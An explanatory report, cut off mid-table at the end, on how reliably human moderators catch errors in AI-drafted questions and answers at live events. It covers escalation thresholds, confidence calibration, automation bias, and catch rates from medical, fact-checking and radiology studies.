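# Human moderators checking AI answers live: how reliably they catch errors

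## What happens when a person checks an AI's answers before an audience sees them?

In a moderated AI question-and-answer session, the AI sorts the audience's questions, drafts answers to them, or does both. A human moderator can approve, edit, hold or reject the AI's output before the audience sees it. Organisers run these sessions at conferences, webinars, staff meetings and live shopping shows, where questions can arrive faster than a speaker can read them.

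Few good figures exist on how often moderators catch an AI's mistakes at live events. Most of the available numbers come from fact-checking, medicine and laboratory experiments, where reviewers did different work, often with no audience waiting. A wrong answer can get through because the moderator reads it and approves it, or because the moderator never receives it.

### From the question to the screen

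Suppose a company uses Poll Everywhere, an audience-polling service, to run an online staff meeting about its new pension plan, and an employee types "Can I join if I work part time?" Participants follow a link or scan a QR code and type whatever they like. In an unmoderated session, their questions go straight into a scrolling feed on the screen. Moderation was a late addition to the current version of the product, with a target date of November 2025 on Poll Everywhere's roadmap.

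When an organiser switches on "Require Approval" in Poll Everywhere, questions sent from phones wait in a queue before they appear on the screen. Anyone with the link to a separate moderation panel can approve or reject questions there. The AI Moderator is off by default, so every question waits for a person. On "Automatic", the AI approves or rejects each question for relevance and appropriateness. The organiser can type in guidance, such as an instruction to approve only questions about the pension plan. If the field is blank, the AI applies a general standard of professional appropriateness.

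The moderator can reverse any of these automatic decisions at any time. However, an approved question appears on the presenter's screen immediately, so people may have already read it by the time the moderator takes it down. The audience doesn't see an automatically rejected question unless the moderator looks for it and approves it.

Other event tools do more to a question before anyone reads it. OpenFloor, for example, groups similar questions, filters out spam and off-topic questions, and ranks the rest by relevance and audience engagement. It might put the part-time employee's question in a group headed "Who can join the plan?"

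Bambuser's *AI Moderator*, a tool for live shopping shows, drafts answers for a human moderator to check, whereas Poll Everywhere's moderation covers only questions, which the speaker still has to answer. Before the show, staff enter information about the host, the brand, shipping and seasonal matters, and the tool also reads the pages of the products on sale. When a viewer asks something that this material covers, the tool drafts a reply and marks the question with an icon. The moderator opens the draft and can edit it, but it goes out only when the moderator clicks to send it. When the tool finds nothing relevant, it offers no draft, and the moderator answers unaided. Bambuser says answering a chat message without the tool takes more than 60 seconds on average, and promises to cut that to a fraction.

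A system can also attach a confidence score to each draft and use it to decide which drafts a person sees. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) describes five steps called solve, score, select, intervene and release. The model answers, a score estimates how likely the answer is to be right, the lowest-scoring answers go to a person or to a second round of computation, and the rest go straight out. Escalation means passing an item to the moderator instead of releasing it automatically, and the confidence threshold is the score at or below which the system escalates. With a threshold of 80%, a draft reading "All employees can join from 1 January" at 95% confidence would go to the audience with no human check, even if the plan excludes anyone working under 20 hours a week.

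A 95% confidence score is reliable only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 95 in 100 of the answers a well-calibrated AI scores at 95% are correct.

### Reviewing everything or only what the AI escalates

In full review, a person checks every item. Poll Everywhere sends every question to a person when its AI setting is off, and Bambuser requires a person to approve every AI-drafted reply. In selective review, a person checks only the escalated items, as in YouTube live chat. According to YouTube's *Moderate live chat*, the platform holds some messages for a moderator to show or hide, while the others appear as usual. A held message stays hidden unless the moderator shows it. It then appears at the time its author originally entered it, so a message released after two minutes appears two minutes back in the stream.

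In Poll Everywhere's "Automatic" setting, the AI decides on each question and the moderator can overrule it afterwards. Some products drop human approval altogether. Johnson's *AI Moderator for On-Demand Events* says the webinar service Demio lets an AI answer viewers of recorded sessions directly, and staff read the chat history later. The video-shopping company Firework lets its assistant answer viewers during live events, under a standing notice that responses "may not always be accurate" (*Add AI Co-Pilot Disclaimer*).

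Organisers who choose selective review can either set a score threshold and review every answer below it, or set the number of answers a person has time to review. Gulati and Wunder analyse a fixed number: if a reviewer can handle 40 answers, the system sends the 40 with the lowest scores. This method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't need to be calibrated. It is harder to apply at a live event, because the system can't rank all the answers until the last question has been asked. A live tool can instead rank small batches or use a threshold. With a threshold, calibration matters again, and a burst of difficult questions can send the moderator more answers than they can check.

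Selective review makes the moderator's workload manageable, but a wrong answer with a high score reaches the audience without the moderator seeing it. Researchers have measured how well AI systems choose which answers to escalate, with mixed results.

### Checking a question and checking an answer

Checking the part-time employee's question is different from checking the answer to it. The moderator has to decide whether the question is relevant, whether the AI has summarised it fairly, and whether it is fit to show, and can nearly always do so from the text on the screen. When the text isn't enough, some tools let the moderator find out more. MeetingPulse, for example, lets the moderator edit an unclear question or send its author a private comment before approving it.

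A moderator checking an answer has to judge whether it is true. "All employees can join from 1 January" is relevant, polite and clearly written, but it could still be wrong about part-time staff. To check, the moderator needs the plan document or a colleague who knows it, and time to consult either. Results on how well people moderate questions are therefore weak evidence of how well they catch false answers.

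Mistakes with questions are also harder to notice when the AI rejects a good one. Usually only the person who asked knows, and the moderator may never come across the question, whereas everyone sees an offensive question that the AI lets through. In the pension meeting, an AI told to approve only questions about the plan might reject "Can I join if I work part time?", mistaking it for a question about employment contracts.

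Moderators' options differ by product. Poll Everywhere marks rejected questions and keeps them in the list of all responses, where the moderator can restore them. Airmeet's *How to "moderate questions" for a session?* says that a rejected question cannot be restored and that the participant has to enter it again. Slido's *Prevent poisonous or inappropriate questions* describes a profanity filter that works in the background without any action from the presenter. Slido offers human review separately, on its paid plans.

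Merging questions can lose one in a way that is even harder to notice. If the employee's question is merged into "Who can join the plan?", a moderator may approve a true answer about the starting date and never learn that someone asked about part-time work.

### Following a wrong answer and missing an unflagged one

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on automated aids of the kind used in cockpits, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. People commit an error of commission when they follow a wrong automated directive without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a moderator approves a wrong draft. They commit an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, as when a moderator overlooks a good question because the filter dropped it, or a wrong answer because the AI released it with high confidence. Under strict selective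 review, though, the design is mostly to blame for an omission, because the moderator was never shown the item.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to miss problems the machine doesn't flag and to follow its wrong advice. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students each worked through 100 events in a simplified flight simulation, and half of the students had an automated aid. The aid failed to flag six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Its users knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. But they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68, because the aid was right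 most of the time.

Those rates do not apply to a live moderator, because the students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, and a moderator has no such gauge for an answer about pensions. Moderators can still make both types of error, however. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found both among novices and experts.

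The students without an aid provide a baseline. Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output, and researchers measure it, when possible, by comparing how people do the same task with and without the AI. If people working alone had missed just as many events, the aid would not be to blame.

Lawyers use the same two words differently, to describe errors in the text that an AI produces. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) calls a made-up court case in a legal brief an error of commission, and a controlling precedent that the brief leaves out an error of omission. Williams argues that a reviewer can check an invented citation against the record but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. The moderator of the pension meeting faces the same difficulty if the draft leaves out a six-month waiting period. Every word of the draft may be true, so someone who reads only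 the draft has no reason to suspect a gap.

### How many errors reach the audience

An escaped error is a wrong item that reaches the audience, whether or not a person looked at it. Three quantities determine how many wrong answers escape:

- *e*, the AI's error rate, meaning the share of all its answers that are wrong;
- *s*, the share of those wrong answers that the system escalates;
- *c*, the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong items shown to a reviewer that the reviewer rejects or corrects.

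A wrong answer can escape by two routes. The system may never escalate it, which happens to a share *e*(1 − *s*) of all answers. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives the same expression for a system in which the second reviewer is another AI. Or the system escalates the wrong answer and the moderator approves it, which happens to a share *e* × *s* × (1 − *c*). Added together, the two routes give

escaped errors as a share of all answers = *e*(1 − *s* × *c*).

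If an AI gives 200 answers with an error rate of 10%, 20 are wrong. Suppose the system escalates 10 of those 20 to a moderator, who catches 60% of the errors they see. The moderator then catches six, or 30% of all the errors. The other 14 reach the audience, 10 because they were never escalated and four because the moderator approved them. Those 14 errors are 7% of all the answers.

| Wrong answers escalated | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors reaching the audience |
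|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 6 | 14 |
| 50% | 90% | 9 | 11 |
| 50% | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 60% | 12 | 8 |

A moderator who sees every error and catches 60% of them lets fewer through than one who sees only half of the errors and catches all of those. This supports full review only if the moderator still catches 60% when reading all 200 answers, and the rate may fall if the moderator is tired or hurried.

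The workload also depends on how many correct answers the system escalates. Suppose it sends the moderator 40 answers, 10 wrong and 30 right. The other 160 go out unread, 10 of them wrong, an error rate of 6.25%. Gulati and Wunder call this the residual risk among unreviewed answers. If the moderator corrects six of the 10 wrong answers and sends out all 40, four are still wrong, a rate of 10%. In this example, an answer the moderator approved is more likely to be wrong than one nobody checked, because the system escalated the doubtful ones.

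An AI check followed by a human check can miss many errors even when each seems reliable. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on American food-assistance payments before the money goes out. It assumes that an AI flags 80% of the errors detectable in a case file and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. Even if staff review every flag, they correct only 64% of the detectable errors. The AI cannot flag an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The simulation also assumes that one flag in five is false and that each flag, real or not, takes five minutes to review. These assumptions describe office work with no audience waiting, so the results are not evidence of how well a live moderator would catch errors.

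The formula ignores severity, so a wrong starting date counts as much as wrong advice that costs someone a pension. Williams lists severity as one of three things to measure, along with how often a tool fails and how likely someone is to catch the failure in time. The formula also ignores false rejections, the correct items that a reviewer blocks or makes worse. A moderator who rejected everything would catch every error, but the audience would get no answers. Williams therefore asks for both the rate at which people accept correct output and the rate at which they catch incorrect output.

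An organiser also cannot work out *s* or *c* from the moderator's log. In the example, the log contains six corrections, but it would contain the same six if the AI had made only six errors and the moderator had caught them all. The organiser can estimate *c* by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the moderator stops. This test can also show whether a change to the procedure helps, such as cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. It doesn't measure *s*, so someone has to check the answers that the AI released by itself to find out which were wrong.

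## Does the AI pass the right answers to the moderator?

The AI passes only some of its wrong answers to the moderator. In most tests, confidence scores identify wrong answers better than chance, but many wrong answers still get high scores. In the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a system that sends an AI fact-checker's least confident verdicts to people. The AI made about 236 errors, but the system sent only about 111 of them to people, leaving about 125 unreviewed.

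This makes *s*, the share of wrong answers the system escalates, about 47% in the formula for escaped errors. A more careful reviewer can't raise that share, because it depends on how the system scores its answers and where the organiser sets the threshold.

### How a system scores its own answers

The simplest method is to ask the AI how confident it is. After it drafts "All employees can join from 1 January", the system asks it to rate the likelihood that the draft is correct from 0 to 100. Getting this stated confidence takes little effort and works with any chatbot. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that it generally works better to ask after the AI has answered than before. On mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well when given after answering, but no better than chance when given before. The improvement was modest for factual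 recall, which is closer to what a pension meeting needs.

The wording of the request also affects how confident a model appears. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. For the last, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure. The three measures barely agreed. Most of the numerical scores were 90 or higher, yet in 27% of those cases the same model passed when given the option. Commercial models are much larger and may be more consistent, but an organiser who tests a tool with one wording can't assume the result holds for another.

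The other common method measures agreement. The system puts the same question to the AI several times, with some randomness in how it writes, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 16 of 20 answers say that part-time staff can join the pension plan and four say they can't, the score is 80%. Generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one, and at a live event it may also take longer.

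An agreement score isn't necessarily the probability that an answer is right. When there are only two possible answers, at least half of the drafts always agree, so the score can't fall below 50% even if the AI is guessing. Neither stated confidence nor agreement checks the draft against the pension plan, and both come from the same AI that may have the facts wrong.

### Setting the threshold

Selective review with a confidence threshold is a simple form of selective prediction, in which a system answers some questions and withholds answers to others. Withholding more answers should lower the error rate among those released, provided the system withholds the ones more likely to be wrong.

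Learning to defer is a related approach that also takes into account how well the moderator can answer the question. Suppose the AI is 70% likely to be right about a tax question and the moderator, who works in personnel, only 50%. On a question about the company's own waiting period, the AI is 85% likely to be right and the moderator 99%. An 80% threshold would escalate the tax question and release the answer about the waiting period. A system that had learned to defer would do the reverse, because the moderator is more likely than the AI to be right only about the waiting period. This requires data on how well moderators handle different kinds of question, which few event organisers have.

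An organiser who uses a plain threshold still has to choose a number. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a procedure for AI agents that do professional work. They run the AI on cases with known answers and record each score and whether the answer was right. They then work out what would have happened at every possible threshold. If *q* is the share of answers that go to a person, *a* is the accuracy of the answers released without review, and *h* is the share of the reviewed answers that end up right, then

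final accuracy = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *h*.

Chatrath and colleagues pick the threshold that reaches a target accuracy with the least review, then test it on new cases, because a threshold can fit one set of cases by luck. Only 46% of the chosen thresholds passed on new cases when they aimed exactly at their targets, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher. An event organiser could do something similar with questions from past meetings, although a few dozen questions would give only a rough estimate.

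### Calibration and telling right from wrong

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers with similar scores, find the gap between each group's average score and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more. A perfect result is zero.

An AI can get that perfect result with scores that are useless for escalation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of an AI that assigns every answer the same score, equal to its overall accuracy. In the earlier example of 200 answers, 20 of them wrong, an AI that scores every answer at 90% is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of them are right. But any threshold sends the moderator either all of the answers or none.

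Now suppose the AI scores every right answer at 60% and every wrong answer at 50%. Its calibration is terrible, with an average gap of 41 percentage points between score and accuracy. Yet if the moderator is sent every answer scored 50% or lower, they receive exactly the 20 wrong ones. The organiser would have to find that threshold by testing, since someone who took the scores at face value and set it at 80% would send the moderator all 200 answers.

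Calibration lets the organiser interpret a score, but the number of errors in a queue of a given length depends on a different property, discrimination. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

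Ghosh and colleagues compared scoring methods on 842 questions and found that different methods did better on each of the two properties. After they adjusted the scores to fit each model's record, stated confidence had a calibration error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for agreement among ten samples. But agreement was about twice as good on a measure of how much accuracy differs between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Stated confidence had a low error because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much like the AI that scores everything at 90%.

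Results for other models vary with the task. Across several sets of questions, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, and more confident answers strongly tended to be right more often. In the clinical work that Chatrath and colleagues studied, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across 16 recent systems, which is better than chance but far from reliable. On one narrow task, identifying a teenager's writing, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found no useful link between confidence and correctness in five of six frontier models. A good result on general knowledge is therefore weak evidence of how well the same AI will flag its mistakes on a company pension plan.

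### An experiment with 1,918 sentences

Jain and colleagues used sentences from replies that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web and labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An error in this experiment means that the fact-checker labeled a false sentence accurate or a true one inaccurate.

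The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers removed badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 verdicts per sentence on average. The majority verdict counted as the AI's answer, and its confidence score was the share of verdicts that agreed with that answer. The scores were fairly well calibrated.

475 people recruited online judged the same sentences without seeing the AI's work. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, the raters' majority vote 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%.

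The researchers then combined the two by keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using the human majority vote otherwise. With 33 usable verdicts, a 20–13 split scores 0.61, so the sentence goes to people, while a 21–12 split scores 0.64, so the AI's verdict stands. This rule left 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

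These averages hide how many of the AI's errors people had a chance to correct. Multiplying out the published percentages gives approximate counts:

| | Sentences | AI errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to people | 280 | 111 | 39.5% |
| AI verdict kept | 1,638 | 125 | 7.6% |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 12.3% |

The 280 sentences selected by confidence score contained about 111 errors, while a random selection of 280 would have contained about 34. The queue had room for all 236 errors, but people missed the other 125 because those sentences had confidence scores too high to be selected.

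The human vote was wrong on about 80 of the 280 sentences. Adding the 125 errors that never reached a person gives about 205 wrong verdicts, or 10.7% of all verdicts, which matches the published accuracy of 89.3%. People corrected some of the AI's errors and overruled some of its correct verdicts, for a net gain of about 30 sentences. If they had judged all 280 correctly, the 125 unseen errors would still have left about 6.5% of all sentences with a wrong verdict.

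At these rates, the AI would send about 29 of every 200 answers to a moderator, and 11 or 12 of those would be wrong. Another 13 wrong answers would go straight to the audience.

The count of unseen errors carries over to live events better than the other findings do. It doesn't depend on how the human raters worked, so an audience and time pressure wouldn't change it. It does depend on the AI, and newer models may make fewer errors or rank them differently. The researchers chose 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the combined accuracy might be lower on new ones.

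The human result is harder to transfer to a live session, which usually has one moderator rather than five or six people voting. In a later round of the study, individual raters working without AI help were right about 67% of the time on the escalated sentences. At that rate, combined accuracy would be about 88.7%, only one percentage point above the AI alone. The raters also took more than two minutes per sentence. They never saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment didn't test whether people would approve a wrong one. Jain and colleagues examined that in later experiments that varied what the AI showed reviewers.

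### Wrong answers with high scores

A confident error is a wrong answer whose score is above the threshold. It can happen when the AI lacks a fact or has learned a false one. If the assistant at the pension meeting relies on last year's brochure, all 20 of its drafts may say part-time staff can't join. The agreement score is then 100%, so the moderator never sees the answer.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's repeated answers agree but are wrong, using graduate-level science questions with four options. Students ran each question 50 times through OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed. A system that released the majority answer to those questions would have been wrong on 48% of them. The questions were unusually hard and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the rate for routine questions at a staff meeting should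 be much lower. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its answers agreed less often, which made agreement a better guide to whether they were right.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them more accurate but can also make their remaining errors harder to detect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and checked how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the rate rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models usually got wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. An organiser who turns reasoning on can therefore expect fewer wrong answers, with a larger proportion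 of them repeated across samples.

Althoubi also describes a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues of errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. A detector that relied on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.46 on those errors, slightly worse than chance, and 0.88 on errors that varied. Taking more samples won't help when they all contain the same mistake.

Stated confidence has the same weakness. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave flagship models from six companies 41 questions about a collection of invented financial and insurance documents. This task is closer than a science exam to the work of a live assistant that answers from company files. When the collection included irrelevant documents, the models gave 167 wrong answers with confidence scores, and 120 of those scores (72%) were 80 or higher. But the automatic grader had rejected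 some correct answers because of their format, and a provisional correction lowered the share to about 50%.

A threshold would have been almost useless for GPT-5.6-sol. When only the relevant documents were present, it scored all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, and the grader marked 83% of them correct. A threshold of 89 would have escalated none of them. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of scores. With the irrelevant documents included, only one of its six answers scored below 60 was correct, compared with 89% of those scored 90 or above, though that top group still contained nine wrong answers.

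Few researchers have measured what share of all errors are confident ones, though this matters most to a moderator. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) lists this as a gap in earlier research on AI systems that judge other systems' work. With a threshold of 0.62, about 53% of the errors made by the fact-checker at DeepMind are confident ones.

### What happens as the threshold rises

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. The new queue includes everything in the old one, so the moderator sees at least as many of the AI's errors. But the queue is longer, and the added answers are more often right than those already in it, so the moderator has to read more to find each error.

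In the DeepMind experiment, raising the threshold from 0.62 to 0.75 would have increased the queue from 280 sentences to 611, almost a third of the total, without improving the final answers. Jain and colleagues found that the combination of people and AI beat the AI alone only at thresholds below about 0.74. When people judged every sentence, accuracy fell to 80.6%. As the threshold rose, people received more sentences on which the AI was usually right, and they replaced some of its correct verdicts with wrong ones.

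That decline came partly from the design, in which the human vote always replaced the AI's verdict. A live moderator can leave a draft alone unless there is a clear reason to change it, which should reduce false rejections but could also let more wrong drafts through. The DeepMind figures therefore can't show the best threshold for a live event, but they show that a longer queue can contain more errors without leading to better answers.

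Queues can also grow in jumps, because AI systems tend to give round numbers as scores and many answers can share the same one. If 60 of 200 drafts score exactly 95, moving the threshold from 94 to 95 adds all 60 to the queue. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the systems Chatrath and colleagues tested, used only five different scores across 750 cases. On the cases they used to choose its threshold, no threshold short of reviewing everything met their target. Scores based on agreement among samples have the same problem when there are few samples, since ten drafts can produce at most ten different scores.

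### Two AIs with the same accuracy

How steeply the queue grows depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and an AI's accuracy is a poor predictor of that. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, asked 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. A system's accuracy had almost no correlation with its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

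GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the cases used to set the thresholds, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% accuracy for the AI and its reviewers together, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of the new cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence also better predicted its own errors, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

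In the 375 cases in the final test, that is 147 reviews for GPT-5.4 and 111 for Sonnet 5. The published figures also imply that GPT-5.4 would have released about 50 wrong verdicts without review, and Sonnet 5 about 43. Sonnet 5 therefore needed less human work and still released fewer wrong verdicts.

The exact size of the gap is less reliable. Only certain thresholds are available, so a system may have to overshoot the target, as both of these did. In another pair with equal accuracy, Qwen 3.7 Plus had the better confidence scores but needed review of 61.9% of its answers, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because the nearest usable threshold took it far beyond the target.

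No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, either. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They calculated that Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers were right at least 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need at least 80.5%. The human majority in the DeepMind experiment was right on 71.3% of the sentences it received. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but reviewers with that accuracy would have been good enough for Sonnet 5 to meet the target, though not for GPT-5.4.

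## How many errors do reviewers catch when they have time?

Reviewers with no deadline for each item have caught between 0% and more than 90% of errors. Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients had the task most like a moderator's, and they caught about a third. The best results, around 90%, came from some experienced radiologists and from professional transcriptionists, who could compare each text with a recording. None of these reviewers had an audience waiting, so their catch rates are a baseline for judging how time pressure affects moderators.

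### Doctors checking replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care doctors to check replies that an AI had drafted to patients' messages. The study appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. It was a simulation, so no real patient received the replies. Each doctor saw 18 messages with drafts and could edit a draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a planted error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

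- a typing error in the name of a drug;
- out-of-date advice on Covid-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so 25% to 35% caught each one. Only five doctors noticed the ketoacidosis. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

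Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. An organiser who counts every edited answer as properly checked will therefore overestimate how well the review works.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the 20 doctors said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Yet 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one draft with an error in it, so a moderator's good opinion of an AI tool is weak evidence that the moderator is catching its mistakes.

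Deciding whether to send a short AI reply is much like a moderator's job of checking a drafted answer. The doctors probably knew their subject better than most event moderators know pensions, but recognising an emergency from a written message is harder than checking a starting date. Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project mentions a time limit for each message. All 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how much of the failure was due to over-reliance on the AI.

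### Errors on the page and errors in the evidence

Readers can spot some errors from the text alone, but they find others only by checking a claim against the evidence. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, planted both kinds in material that they gave to 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company. The participants first edited a plan for a data analysis, then criticised a finished notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. The instructions described both as the work of the participant's AI agent. The participants had no AI help and no deadline for each defect, but only about 30 minutes for both tasks.

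The analysis was about which employees used Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and whether heavier users spent more or less time in meetings and on email. Five of the eight planted defects were visible in the wording. For example, the plan discarded employees who hadn't used Copilot, which made it impossible to calculate what share of staff used it. Fourteen of the 20 participants objected to this. Twelve complained that the analysis measured use in only one way, and 12 that it compared departments but ignored seniority. Eight criticised the choice of chart. Only five objected to an arbitrary rule for what counted as a meaningful correlation, which the notebook then interpreted as cause and effect.

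To find the other three defects, reviewers had to check the notebook's claims against its code and numbers. Three people noticed that the scale of a chart made three correlations look very different when all were practically zero. Nobody noticed that the commentary described a data-cleaning step the code never performed, or that the commentary omitted the main result, that Copilot use had almost no relationship with time spent in meetings or on email.

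In total, participants caught 51% of the defects visible in the wording and 5% of those that needed a check. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the five defects visible in the wording appeared in both the plan and the notebook, so people had two chances to catch them. In the notebook alone, they caught 28% of the five. That figure may understate how many they noticed, since some people probably saw no need to repeat a complaint they had already made about the plan.

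Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating, and with 20 participants and eight defects the exact rates mean little. Some participants may also have noticed a defect but thought it too minor to mention. Still, the evidence was in the same notebook as the claims, so lack of access can't explain why hardly anyone used it. A moderator usually has to open another document to check a claim, but a two-sentence answer contains far fewer claims than a notebook, so 5% is probably too low for a moderator who has the pension plan open and checks the answer against it.

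### Checking medical notes against a recording

The strongest evidence that human review works comes from medical dictation. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), human review reduced the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice software for clinical notes, also reports these figures.

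Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. To find the errors, the researchers played each recording repeatedly and at different speeds to make their own transcript. They then compared this transcript with the note at every stage. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's meaning and so affect the patient's care. In one case the software wrote "Verapamil" when the doctor had said "Rapamune", a different drug.

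| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut the number of these errors by 91%, and the doctors cut the remainder by about half. Both figures are net of any mistakes they introduced while editing. The errors that reached the doctors were ones a professional had already missed, so their lower figure doesn't prove that they were less careful.

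There is better evidence that some doctors barely read the notes. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank surrounded by question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three instances the missing word was clinically significant. The doctors weren't short of time in the usual sense, since half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours after coming back to them. But Zhou and colleagues measured only this delay, and the doctors may have read each note in seconds.

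The 91% reduction came from an easier kind of checking than most moderators do. The transcriptionist had a recording that settled what the text should say. The study counted only departures from the dictation as errors, so if a doctor dictated something false and the software copied it faithfully, that did not count. Many of the software's mistakes were also obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial". O'Kane and colleagues point out that AI-drafted notes read fluently even when they leave out or invent something important. The result supports having moderators compare each draft with a reliable source, but it is poor evidence for what they catch by reading the draft alone.

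Radiologists have also done well at finding planted errors without a recording. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, extra words, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less experienced ones caught 80.0%. Even the fastest reader spent about 25 seconds on each report. In a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note, which is usually longer than a radiology report and needs rewriting as well as checking.

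Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, found a larger effect of experience. They gave radiologists 100 Chinese emergency reports containing 64 planted errors. In their main comparison, radiologists still in training caught 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, while more experienced ones caught between 68.8% and 93.8%. Many of these errors were contradictions within a report. In one type of omission, for instance, the report described fluid in the sinuses but concluded "Normal study". A careful reader with enough medical knowledge can find such an error without seeing the scan, just as a moderator can spot a draft that gives two different starting dates.

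### Which errors people catch

How many errors reviewers catch depends on the kind of error and on what they need to recognise it. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians looked for important information missing from AI summaries of medical records. Without automatic flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions.

| Error | Reviewers | What they needed | Caught |
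|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact: misspelt drug name | Doctors (Biro and colleagues) | Knowledge of drug names | 25–35% |
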